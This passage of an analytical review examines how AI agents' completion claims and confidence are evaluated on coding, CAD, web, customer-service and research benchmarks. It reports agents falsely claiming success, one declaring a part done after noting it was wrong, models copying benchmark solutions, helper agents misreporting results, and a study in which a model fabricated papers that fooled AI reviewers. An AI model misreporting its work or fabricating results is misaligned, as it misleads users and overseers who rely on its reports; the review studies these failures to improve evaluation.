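A few months later OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark that Kaddour and colleagues used. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated each one, a researcher made the final decision, and 200 tasks were judged broken (27.4% of the 731). Five experienced engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and based on their verdicts 249 were broken (34.1%).

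Suppose that 30 of the 100 tasks in the experiment were broken, and that the tests had rejected a correct solution on all of them. The true success rates would be 30 points higher than measured. GPT's overconfidence when reviewing finished patches would shrink from 38 points to 8, Gemini's from 55 to 25, and Claude's from 34 to 4. This calculation assumes the most favourable case for the agents on every broken task, so it is not an estimate of their true overconfidence.

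The faults that OpenAI found do not all favour the agents:

- Some tests are too strict and demand details that the task never mentions, so they can reject correct solutions.
- Some task descriptions leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce. These also produce wrong failures, if the description is taken as the success criterion.
- Some descriptions are misleading, or contradict the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the task asks for one space and the hidden test expects two.
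- Some tests check too little, so incomplete solutions can pass. The agent-assisted review found this to be the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%.

Leaving out the tasks with weak tests lowers the share that could hide a correct solution to between 23% and 25%. The table shows how the ordinary reviewers' overconfidence would change under each assumption. The last row shows the result if SWE-bench Pro has the same share of wrong passes that Yu and colleagues found on SWE-bench Verified, and no wrong failures.

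| Overconfidence, in percentage points | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 38 | 55 | 34 |
| All broken tasks hid a correct solution | 8 | 25 | 4 |
| Only those with faults other than weak tests did | 13–15 | 30–32 | 9–11 |
| One pass in five was wrong | 45 | 59 | 39 |

Even the middle rows favor the agents, because an agent that fails a broken task might have failed it anyway, and an agent can pass a broken task. OpenAI reports that the best model now passes 80.3% of the public tasks, so if 30% are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may not reflect the agent's own work. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

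OpenAI may also have undercounted wrong passes. Its filter used failed attempts as part of its evidence, which makes strict tests easier to find than weak ones. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a Claude-assisted audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, in which weak tests were a very common problem. One task was to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but the tests always supplied an email address. The audit also found a wrong failure, caused by a test for an "is not one of" operator that required the opposite of the correct answer. The post gives no rate for either kind of error, so it can't show which has the larger effect.

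The ordinary reviewers remain overconfident under every assumption in the table. The result is less certain for reviewers told to look for bugs. Their measured overconfidence was 26 points for GPT, 40 for Gemini and 20 for Claude. In the extreme case, Gemini would still be overconfident by 10 points, but GPT would be underconfident by 4 and Claude by 10.

Test errors are also unlikely to explain why the agents were so poor at picking out failed patches. If 30 of GPT's 65 recorded failures were really successes, and the errors were unrelated to its confidence, the AUROC of its ordinary reviews would rise only from 0.58 to 0.65. Claude's would rise from 0.55 to 0.58 and Gemini's from 0.51 to 0.52.

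### Agents that must measure before claiming success

Computer-aided design (CAD) allows a more exact test of agents' predictions, because a program can measure the finished part. Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026), in *Done Is Not Correct*, gave models 13 tasks, such as making a flange with a ring of bolt holes. The models wrote code that built each part, and the checker measured its dimensions, volume, centre of mass and hole positions. Each of the 122 checks had a published tolerance.

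Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.7-Max attempted every task three times under each of three conditions, making 156 attempts per condition. The agents could declare a part done (a completion claim) and state the probability that it met every requirement.

In the first condition, the agent wrote the code once and saw no measurements. In the second, it received measurements of the part and could revise its code, but the program would not accept a completion claim until the agent had seen measurements of its final version. The measurements did not include the required values or a pass/fail result. In the third, the same model acted as planner, coder and checker, and the checker decided from the measurements whether the part was finished.

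| | One try, no measurements | Measure before claiming | Planner, coder and checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 64.1% | 77.6% | 61.5% |
| Attempts with a completion claim | 98% | 80.8% | 57.1% |
| Share of claims that were true | 64.1% | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| False successes with a valid part | 22 (14.1%) | 5 (3.2%) | 4 (2.6%) |
| ECE | 0.324 | 0.091 | 0.110 |

A false success occurs when an agent claims to have completed a task but the attempt failed. Rodrigues and colleagues count only cases where the code produced a valid solid part, since these are hard to notice. With no measurements, the agents also made 33 false claims about code that produced no valid part, but a user would discover those as soon as the code ran.

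Requiring measurements cut the less visible false successes from 22 to 5. Across matched attempts, the requirement removed 18 false successes and created one, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The three-role version made about as few false claims, but it succeeded less often and withheld 11 correct parts.

To find out why the second condition worked, Rodrigues and colleagues ran it again with the same measurements but without the new rule, so the agent could submit new code and declare it done in the same message. False successes rose from 5 to 14, and the share of completion claims that were true fell from 96.0% to 67.6%. The success rate was 64.1%, the same as with no measurements.

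Rodrigues and colleagues therefore credit the claim rule, not the feedback. The evidence is strong for the accuracy of the claims but weaker for the number of false successes, where the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.056) and Qwen's result was in the opposite direction. Two of the four models also did the rerun three months later. The rule still depends on the feedback, because it works by making the agent look at the measurements. Offering the measurements seems to help much less when an agent can finish without reading them.

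Agents still made some false claims after seeing the measurements. DeepSeek made a bushing whose central hole was 15 mm deep instead of the required 30 mm. In its final message, it noted that the hole was half the required depth but still declared the part done, with a confidence of 0.60.

The fall in expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.324 to 0.091 overstates how much the agents' predictions improved. The calculation leaves out attempts with no stated confidence, which were more common when the agents had to measure first. In that condition, stated confidence averaged about 97%, while 77.6% of all attempts succeeded. If the missing predictions had averaged the same, overconfidence would have been about 20 percentage points, compared with 33 when the agents saw no measurements.

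AUROC shows more clearly whether the predictions became more useful. It rose from 0.72 to 0.98 for Haiku and from 0.65 to 0.83 for DeepSeek. Sonnet succeeded every time under the measurement rule, so there were no failures to distinguish from successes. Qwen's AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.50 because it gave a confidence of 1.0 whether it succeeded or not. Its ECE still improved, from 0.149 to 0.051, because it succeeded more often.

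### Exact measurements and an ambiguous bracket

Even this checker gave some wrong verdicts. After an engineering review of their tests, Rodrigues and colleagues added stricter checks and applied them to 519 stored attempts, including some from earlier versions of the experiment. The new checks changed 18 verdicts from pass to fail and none from fail to pass. In one case, Haiku had made a plate whose four holes stopped partway through. The old checks missed this because they did not measure hole depth.

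The corrections lowered the measured success rate by only 3.5 points, but they raised the number of false successes with a valid part from 31 to 48. A small rate of wrong passes can therefore have little effect on average overconfidence but a large effect on the count of false successes.

The exact tolerances mattered much less. Halving every tolerance changed no verdicts, and quadrupling them still left 15 false successes without measurements and 5 with them. Most of the errors were large, such as a missing feature or a hole in the wrong place.

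One of the three researchers, a mechanical engineer who had written neither the tasks nor the checker, then judged 81 parts without seeing the checker's verdicts. The sample included every false success from the main experiment. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.64, below the team's target of at least 0.8.

Ten of the 14 disagreements concerned one L-shaped bracket. The specification gave a base of 60 by 40 mm and a wall 8 mm thick. The checker placed the wall inside the 40 mm, while the engineer added it outside, making the bracket 48 mm deep. Without the bracket, kappa rose to 0.87. The engineer disagreed with four of the remaining 62 verdicts, each time passing a part that the checker had failed.

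The bracket accounted for 13 of the 31 false successes in Rodrigues and colleagues' main experiment. The engineer passed nine of those 13 parts, so some of the measured overconfidence comes from the choice of reading. When they left the bracket out, measuring first still reduced false successes from 16 of 144 attempts to 2.

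## Web navigation: completion claims and what happened on the site

A web agent changes a company's records but usually sees them only through the site's pages, whereas the CAD agents could measure the part they had made. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) includes a task to return an item on a copy of a shopping site. The researchers altered the network so that it sent back a false confirmation. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted the return, received the confirmation and declared itself finished at step 5 without checking the order's status. The site had recorded no return. On the unmodified site, the same agent completed the task.

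### How a web task gets its label

Evaluators can compare the agent's answer with an expected one, inspect the final page or the site's database, have people review the recorded steps, or ask an AI judge. Here is how each method could give a return the wrong label:

| Source of the label | A completed return counts as a failure | A failed task counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's answer | The agent writes "20 dollars" and the checker expects "$20.00" | The agent reports the right refund but never submits the return |
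| The final page | The agent takes another valid route and ends on a different page, or the site has moved its confirmation page | The page shows a confirmation, but the server has recorded nothing |
| The database | A site update has renamed the field that the checker reads | The return is there, but the agent also cancelled another order and the checker ignores it |
| Human review | The screenshots miss the moment of submission | The reviewer trusts a false confirmation |
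| An AI judge | The judge expects the usual route and rejects a valid alternative | The agent's confident closing message persuades the judge |

A database check is the most direct of these, provided it also looks for side effects. Yin and colleagues list the changes each task requires and the data the agent must leave alone. For example, an agent told to mark five unread invoice emails as read must change those five and no others. Their six main agents made 3,114 attempts on altered sites. In about 330 of these, the agent made every required change but broke a rule about what to leave alone. A checker that looked only for the required changes would have counted these as successes, raising the measured success rate by about 11 percentage points.

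Evaluators rarely have access to the database of a live website, and live sites change. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) sampled 650 tasks from Mind2Web, an older web benchmark, and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. They then built Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live sites. At least two people labelled each attempt from the task description, the agent's actions and the screenshots, and a third settled any disagreement.

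### What a completion claim is worth

Most web agents never state a probability of success. They end with a completion claim, which looks the same whether the agent is 60% or 99% sure. Evaluators can still measure claim precision, the share of completion claims that are true. They can also count false successes, but the rate depends heavily on what they divide by.

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent built on the model Qwen3.7-Plus on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work that includes some web browsing. The agent succeeded on 290 tasks and failed on 71. It claimed completion 331 times, and 64 of those claims were false.

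| Divide the 64 false successes by | Rate | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| All 361 attempts | 17.7% | How often a user who hands over a task gets a false claim |
| The 331 completion claims | 19.3% | How often a claim is wrong |
| The 71 failures | 90.1% | How often a failure comes with a claim of success |

Claim precision is 80.7%, which sounds fairly good. But the agent succeeded on 80.3% of all its attempts, so its claims told a user almost nothing new. To see why, let $p$ be the success rate, $s$ the share of successes that end with a claim, and $f$ the share of failures that do:

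$$\text{claim precision} = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

If an agent claims completion equally often whether it succeeds or fails, $s$ equals $f$ and claim precision equals the success rate. This agent claimed completion on 92% of its successes and 90% of its failures. As a prediction of success, the claim has an AUROC of 0.51. In the seven failures where it did not claim completion, the agent ran out of steps six times and a content filter stopped it once. The agent had an action for reporting failure but never used it.

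Kumar and colleagues also tested UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much weaker agent, on the same tasks. Its claim precision was 44.9% and its success rate 32.1%. Its claims are less reliable than the stronger agent's but more informative, because an attempt that ends with a claim is 13 percentage points more likely to have succeeded than the average attempt. These figures imply that at most 58% of its failures ended with a claim (the share if it claimed every success), compared with 90% for the stronger agent. Which agent looks better therefore depends on whether false claims are measured as a share of all claims or of all failures.

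The stronger agent's reasoning was a better warning of failure than its completion claims. Phrases such as "going in circles" or "not working" appeared in 83% of its failed attempts and 45% of its successful ones. The frequency of these phrases predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.76. The total amount of text the agent produced was a slightly better predictor, at 0.80, because failed attempts tended to be longer.

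### False success in customer service and everyday apps

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) counted false successes in 9,876 attempts at tau2-bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. The agents ran on eight models. A program compared the final state of the company's records with the required state, and 1,730 attempts failed.

Advani then sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message. A phrase such as "has been processed" marked a false success, while "I cannot" or a transfer to a human marked an admitted failure. Messages with both kinds of wording, or neither, counted as unclear. Human labels matched this sorting for 91.5% of a sample of 200 failures.

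| | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,797 | 4,029 | 4,050 |
| Failures | 393 | 895 | 442 |
| Failures with a false claim of success | 45% | 47% | 3% |
| Failures that the agent admitted | 38% | 28% | 79% |
| Unclear | 17% | 24% | 18% |
| False successes as a share of all attempts | about 10% | about 10% | 0.4% |

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check the state of the system independently, so a false claim might be caught before the conversation ends. This could explain why false success was so rare there, but Advani treats it only as a hypothesis. Telecom was the only domain where the customer could check, it had just 15 false successes, and its tasks also differ from the others in other ways.

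False success made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 but 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model is trained to reason before it answers, but its reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked rather than checks on whether it had.

The same analysis covers AppWorld, where coding agents work in simulated apps and can record "success" or "fail" in a database when they stop, so the evaluator doesn't need to interpret their wording. Agents recorded a status in 1,879 failed attempts. The status was "success" in 1,425 of them (75.8%) and "fail" in the other 454.

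This percentage also depends on which attempts it excludes. The two agent designs behind these attempts recorded "success" 2,014 times, so about 71% of their success claims were false. False successes made up about 41% of all 3,510 attempts, many of which ended with no status. But every attempt marked "fail" had failed.

Advani left out two other designs because their software recorded "success" every time they finished. These automatic claims are not evidence of what the agent believes. The AppWorld agents ran on GPT-4o and other models from the same period, so their rates may not apply to current agents.

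### Why AI judges missed the false successes

If agents' claims are unreliable, another model could read the record instead. Advani asked five models to judge whether tau2-bench attempts had succeeded, and measured how well their verdicts separated false successes from true ones. Each model judged under each of five sets of instructions, such as going through a checklist or judging without the agent's closing message.

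Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest AUROC, 0.64, when it was given the record without the closing message. It did no better (0.63) when given the whole record and the task's full specification, including the expected actions.

Advani's explanation is that the judges took confident language as evidence of completion. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated attempts that ended confidently 0.27 to 0.36 closer to "completed" than attempts that ended with the agent admitting failure. Some difference is reasonable, because an agent that admits failure usually has failed. But real successes and false claims of success both end confidently, so judges can't use confident language to tell them apart.

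Closing language can't be the whole explanation, since Sonnet reached only 0.64 without it. Even without the closing message, a judge has to compare each recorded action with the customer's request, and the judges seem to have been poor at this too.

The judges also scored at most 0.54 on AppWorld, but this is much weaker evidence against them because that test compared false successes with admitted failures. No attempt in either group was completed, so a perfect judge would have given them all the same verdict and scored 0.5.

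A simple classifier based on word frequencies did much better on tau2-bench, with an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks not used in training. If people reviewed the 10% of attempts it ranked as most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge. Half of the attempts it flagged would be false alarms. Its AUROC fell below 0.70 when it was trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse.

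Some of the classifier's advantage could come from the labels, because Advani used wording to identify the false successes but not the true ones. But a version trained without the closing messages did almost as well as one trained on them alone, with an AUROC of 0.92 compared with 0.93 when training and test attempts could come from the same tasks.

### When the site gives misleading feedback

Yin and colleagues tested how unexpected website behavior affects agents' completion claims. Their benchmark has 519 tasks on seven websites, and agents attempt each task once on the normal site and once on an altered version. The changes include decoy records, slow responses, temporary errors and false confirmations. The instruction and success criterion stay the same, and a competent user can notice each problem and work around it. On a sample of 140 tasks, people succeeded on their first attempt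 76% of the time on the normal sites and 66% of the time on the altered ones.

The six agents that read the text of each page lost 23 percentage points on average. The table shows their results on the altered sites:

| | Success rate | Attempts with a completion claim | Share of those attempts that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.5% | 99–100% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.6% | 99–100% | 57% |
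| GPT-5.4 | 35.1% | 99–100% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 99–100% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.6% | about 65% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.1% | about 65% | 58% |

The Gemini and GPT agents claimed completion almost every time, so their claims could not show which attempts had failed. Yin and colleagues point out that the Claude agents claimed completion less often, but their claims were no more accurate. However, the Claude agents also succeeded less often than three of the other four agents, and the share of their claims that were correct was about 14 points above their success rates. Roughly half of their failures ended with a completion claim, compared with nearly all of the other agents' failures. The Claude agents did not necessarily report the other half as failures, because an attempt can also end when the agent runs out of steps or time.

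A completion claim also does not always assert success, because in this benchmark it is the action that ends the attempt. Still, most of the agents seem to have believed that they had succeeded. Across these six agents and three others that saw only screenshots, 1,887 failures ended with a completion claim while a required change was missing. In 1,454 of them, the agent's final reasoning included a word such as "saved" or "submitted".

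False confirmations like the one in the return task were the most damaging of the common changes. They affected 504 of the six agents' attempts, and 70% of those failed. Reading the order's status again would have revealed the problem.

The researchers designed these sites to cause mistakes, so the table doesn't show how often completion claims are false in ordinary browsing. But the Gemini and GPT agents also failed 28% to 67% of the tasks on the normal sites. If they claimed completion as often there, many of those claims were false too.

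In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on ten websites they built for testing. A program checked the page after every action, so the labels didn't depend on the agents' reports. The hardest change made some buttons respond only to a double click. The average share of checkpoints that agents passed fell from 54% to 26% when the site gave no notice of the change, and to 31% when it displayed an instruction. People passed every checkpoint in both cases and needed less than one extra step on average.

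Agents claimed more successes than they achieved even on the unmodified sites. When the buttons changed, their successes fell sharply but their claims stayed comparatively high. In the worst case, they claimed 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved, so at most 19% of their claims could have been correct.

### How far to trust the labels

Some apparent false successes are mistakes by the checker. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, had people review every attempt by GPT-5.5 that the automatic checker had marked as failed on the benchmark's 165 tasks, in four setups. The reviewers found 9 to 14 successes per setup among these attempts. Counting these raised the success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points, to between 35% and 38%.

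Many of the missed successes were correct answers in the wrong format, or changes to the site that the checker didn't detect. In one attempt, the agent correctly found that the drive from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport takes about three hours and 24 minutes, but it wrote its final commands in an invalid format, and the benchmark recorded an error. In another attempt, the agent entered the dates for a sales report but never ran it. The reviewers still counted this as a failure, although the agent had reported substantial progress in its notes.

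The checker therefore rejected between 16% and 25% of the attempts that had succeeded. This is the rate $b$ in the label-error formula for coding tests. Errors this large would not explain the results on the altered sites. If the checker there had also missed 25% of GPT-5.4's successes and made no other errors, the agent's true success rate would be about 47% instead of 35%, and more than half of its completion claims would still be false. A database check is also less likely to reject an answer because of its format.

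Gan and colleagues reviewed only the failures, so their corrections could only raise the success rate. Xue and colleagues report that automatic rules erred in both directions on AgentRewardBench, a collection of 1,302 attempts with human labels. On WebArena, the larger benchmark from which WebArena-Lite comes, human reviewers counted 55.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts as successes, but the rules counted only 30.8%. Across all agents, the reviewers also judged about a fifth of the attempts that the rules passed to be failures.

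When no fixed rule can determine whether an agent succeeded, evaluators can use an AI judge. Xue and colleagues designed one called WebJudge for Online-Mind2Web. It lists the task's requirements, picks out the relevant screenshots and decides whether the agent succeeded. It ignores the agent's final answer, because false statements there had misled an earlier judge into passing failed attempts. Running on OpenAI's o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with the human labels on 85.7% of attempts. Always giving the more common verdict for each agent would have matched the labels on about 67%.

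An agent's measured overconfidence can still depend on which model judges its attempts. People counted 61.3% of the attempts by OpenAI's Operator agent as successes. WebJudge counted 58.3% with o4-mini and 71.8% with GPT-4o. Switching between these two judge models would change Operator's measured overconfidence by 13.5 percentage points.

Evaluators can correct an average like this with a sample of human ratings, but many verdicts can be wrong even when the average is nearly correct. Using o4-mini, WebJudge underestimated Operator's success rate by 3 percentage points, yet 16.3% of its verdicts differed from the human labels. If those errors were unrelated to the agent's confidence, they would lower the measured AUROC from a true value of 0.80 to about 0.70.

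WebJudge's 85.7% agreement is compatible with the judges' poor results on tau2-bench, because a judge can agree with people on most attempts and still miss many of the false successes. The WebJudge figure covers every attempt, including easily recognised failures such as an agent stuck on the wrong page. The judges on tau2-bench had to separate true successes from failures that ended with a confident claim, and they had no screenshots.

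## Scientific work: results that can be checked and judgments that cannot

A shop's database can show whether an agent returned an item, but no single record shows whether a research project succeeded. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to design an alarm for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm should go off when the model becomes less accurate on new data, before anyone has labelled that data. An agent could write working code, report accurate numbers and still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

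"Did it succeed?" therefore covers at least five questions. The times below are rough:

| Question | Who can supply the label | Time needed | What an 80% prediction means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the code run? | The computer | Minutes to hours | 80 of 100 such programs finish without errors |
| Do the reported numbers reproduce? | Anyone with the code, data and random seeds | About as long as the original runs | 80 of 100 reruns match within a set tolerance |
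| Do the data support the claim? | A researcher who knows the statistics | Hours to days | 80 of 100 such claims survive an independent check |
| Is the method sound? | Specialists, who may disagree | Days to weeks | It depends on which specialists, and how many must agree |
| Is the finding new and important? | Specialists for novelty, later research for importance | Days for novelty, perhaps years for importance | Very little until someone names the judges and a date |

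Labels for the later questions also depend on scarce experts. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) told groups of agents to make progress in several areas of theory and physical science. Within weeks, the agents produced so much that the two researchers estimate a full review would take them months. They found no major error in the part they had checked, but most of the results still have no verdict.

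Mathematical results can be checked faster, because a computer can verify every step of a formal proof. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a claimed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow that OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to produce and another 17 hours to formalize and check. Mathematicians still had to confirm that the formal statement matched the claim.

### Why one probability is not enough

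An AI research system's success rate can depend heavily on how success is defined. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an independent test of Sakana's AI Scientist, an early system that writes whole papers. Five of its twelve proposed experiments failed because of coding errors, and four of the seven papers from the remaining experiments contained incorrect or invented numbers. Its success rate was 58% if the code only had to run, and 25% if the numbers also had to be right. An agent that always predicted an 80% chance of success would be overconfident by 22 percentage points on the first criterion and 55 on the second.

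Separate predictions avoid this confusion. Here is an invented set for the TabPFN project:

| Outcome | Chance if everything above it holds | Chance of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| All the experiments finish | 98% | 98% |
| A rerun gives the same accuracy figures to within one point | 95% | 93% |
| An independent statistician agrees that the results support the main claim | 75% | 70% |
| At least two of three named specialists find no serious flaw in the method | 70% | 49% |
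| The same specialists would accept the paper at a leading conference | 25% | 12% |

Suppose these figures are right, but the agent reports only that the project is "80% likely to succeed". An evaluator who checks reproducibility will find the agent underconfident by 13 points, while one who asks the specialists about acceptance will find it overconfident by 68. With the separate figures, the user can also see where expert attention would be most useful.

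A project can pass a later question after failing an earlier one. In *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026), agents tried to work out the laws of simulated universes. Some made correct predictions from the wrong mechanism, and others found the right mechanism but made wrong predictions. The experiment was unfinished and had only 20 usable trials, so its rates are unreliable. *Position* (2026), a paper about agents that defend claims their own data contradict, reports that three of five agents on open-ended tasks gave physically incorrect explanations for their choices.

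### Two research projects, judged by the people who knew the answers

Kirgis and colleagues took the TabPFN question from an unpublished paper submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Their second question, from another unpublished submission, was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The agents could not look up either answer, and the original authors could judge the results in detail.

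For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing credits and access to the web. At any time, it could ask for a review from a helper agent that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. It could also use three outside AI reviewing tools. People stepped in to fix a software fault, extend the deadline by a day (included in the six) and ask for more readable writing.

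The agents did all the engineering. They repaired rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code for reproducing their results. The original authors still rejected both papers:

| | Personality traits | TabPFN alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, "reject" | 1, "strong reject" |
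| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The TabPFN agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion "a huge leap". In the other project, David Africa objected that the agent seemed to have picked the personality traits by hand and had measured them in a way that might be circular.

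The agents' own reviews were also negative, but milder. Over fifteen rounds of revision, none recommended acceptance and most gave a "Weak Reject". The closest grade on the authors' form is "borderline reject", 3 out of 6, so the self-reviews were about one grade too high for one paper and two for the other.

A weak reject suggests that a paper needs repairs, while a strong reject suggests that it needs a new approach. The agents made repairs, narrowing their claims and adding caveats until the papers stated their limits accurately but claimed little. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours and never tried another, although more than 100 hours remained. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that better-calibrated reviews might have led the agents to change course.

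That is plausible, but the grade wasn't the only problem. The TabPFN agent's last self-review included nearly the same objection as Nguyen's, that failing with six hand-designed statistics does not prove that nothing would work. The review listed serious faults alongside minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. Both agents also relied too much on the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. The assignment required a paper, so they could not report failure instead. Rerunning the projects with the same comments but a harsher grade would show how much the grade mattered.

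The self-reviews don't show that the agents were overconfident about acceptance either. Their yes-or-no predictions were right both times. But a reviewer that rejected every paper would have done equally well, and discrimination can't be calculated without any accepted papers. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the AI reviewers detected poor work or would have rejected any paper.

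### How much two projects can show

These projects show that an agent can handle the engineering and still fail at the research. Another run of the TabPFN project, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, had many of the same faults, so they probably weren't specific to one model.

However, two failures are weak evidence of how often agents fail. An agent that succeeds on half of such projects would fail two in a row a quarter of the time. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way.

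Blind reviewers would not have these biases, but their verdicts vary. NeurIPS has twice sent the same papers to two committees. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. So even when one committee has accepted a paper, a sensible estimate of the chance that another would accept it is only about 50%.

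Kirgis and colleagues also asked twelve of their collaborators for predictions before sharing any results. The median prediction was a 30% chance of a paper that the original authors would rate at least a weak accept, and a 60% chance of meeting a lower bar, such as an answer that impressed the reviewer without becoming an acceptable paper. The two rejections don't prove that 30% was too high, since two independent projects that each had a 30% chance of success would both fail 49% of the time. The reviewers found a few minor results interesting, but whether those meet the lower bar is a matter of judgment.

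### Checks inside the same pipeline

Many research systems check their own work before a person sees it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run, and only 38% reported any method of checking novelty.

Nine of the systems could propose, test and revise ideas in a closed loop. In seven, the loop only reran experiments mechanically, and in the eighth, the developers claimed validation without an outside check. The ninth had outside validation but predates language-model agents. Ding and colleagues warn that their coders agreed less often about autonomy and novelty than about released files, so these counts are approximate.

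Rerunning an experiment can't reveal a mistake in what it measures. In the personality project, the agent trained models on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait partly by counting words typical of it. Repeating the experiment would give the same numbers without showing whether they measured the trait.

A pipeline can also stop at a lucky result. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka et al., 2025) describes a system that starts from an existing paper and tries up to 50 changes until one beats the original method. If every change were useless but had an independent 5% chance of looking better by luck, the chance of at least one apparent improvement in 50 tries would be 92%. Real changes are not independent, and some are useful, but anyone who sees only the final result still needs to know how many attempts came before it.

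An AI reviewer gave the system's papers an average score of 5.75, compared with 2.75 to 3.30 for papers from three earlier systems. Miyai and colleagues still found important limitations when they inspected the papers, as did reviewers for Agents4Science, a conference for AI-driven research. Miyai and colleagues also list the risk that such systems will learn to raise review scores without improving the science.

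### When AI reviewers accept fabricated papers

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI reviewers would accept papers with no research behind them. The researchers had GPT-5 write machine-learning papers from invented data, using five strategies separately and then all together. Three models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed the papers, and the researchers averaged the models' overall scores.

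To set the pass marks, the researchers first ran the reviewers on 200 real submissions to ICLR, another AI conference. A pass mark of 7 gave an acceptance rate closest to the conference's 32%. A paper that scored 6.67 or above had an estimated chance of at least 50% of being accepted by people.

| Strategy | Accepted at 7 | Accepted at 6.67 | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
|---|---|---|---|
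| Claim very large improvements | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Choose favorable comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Add impressive-looking statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polish the presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Hide a gap in a proof | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

The study's headline figure of 82% is the highest in the table and depends on the lower pass mark. With three whole-number scores, the next possible average below 7 is 6.67, so one point from one reviewer separates the two marks. Even at 7, the fabricated papers did about as well as real submissions or better.

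Reviewers often noticed problems and passed the paper anyway. o3 gave passing scores to 26% to 52% of the papers it had raised an integrity concern about, depending on the strategy. Explicitly asking reviewers to check for fabrication helped only a little. On 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, o3 classified 67% correctly, GPT-4.1 50% and o4-mini 46%, while guessing would get about half right.

Newer models have replaced these reviewers and might do better. Jiang and colleagues also designed the writing agent to deceive, so their study doesn't show how often research agents fabricate results. Kirgis and colleagues found no fabricated results in their agents' final papers. Helper agents had misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each one.

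The experiment shows why acceptance by an AI reviewer is a poor label. Suppose an agent did no research, used the first strategy for every paper, and gave each one a 67% chance of acceptance. It would be perfectly calibrated at the stricter mark.

These reviewers saw only the finished paper. Liu and colleagues cite another audit in which accuracy in detecting hidden faults rose from 53.7% with the paper alone to 81.5% with records of the work. Such records help less in judging importance. Liu and colleagues also cite a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals in which people were more likely to select the proposals that human raters considered novel, but GPT-4o was not.

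### What reproduction benchmarks can label

Reproduction benchmarks have clearer success labels because they start from published research. CORE-Bench gives an agent a study's code and data and checks whether the agent can reproduce the results. PaperBench has agents replicate machine-learning papers by writing the code themselves, and divides each replication into many small requirements that a judge can mark as met or unmet. An agent's prediction that it will meet one requirement is much easier to score than a prediction that it will produce "good research".

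But the original researchers have already chosen the question, the method and the claim. An agent can succeed by faithfully reproducing a flawed study and may get no credit for noticing the flaw. We can therefore learn little from high scores about the later questions in the first table. Kirgis and colleagues say that agents have become far better at reproducing published research over two years, but their own agents failed when they had to decide what evidence would answer a question.

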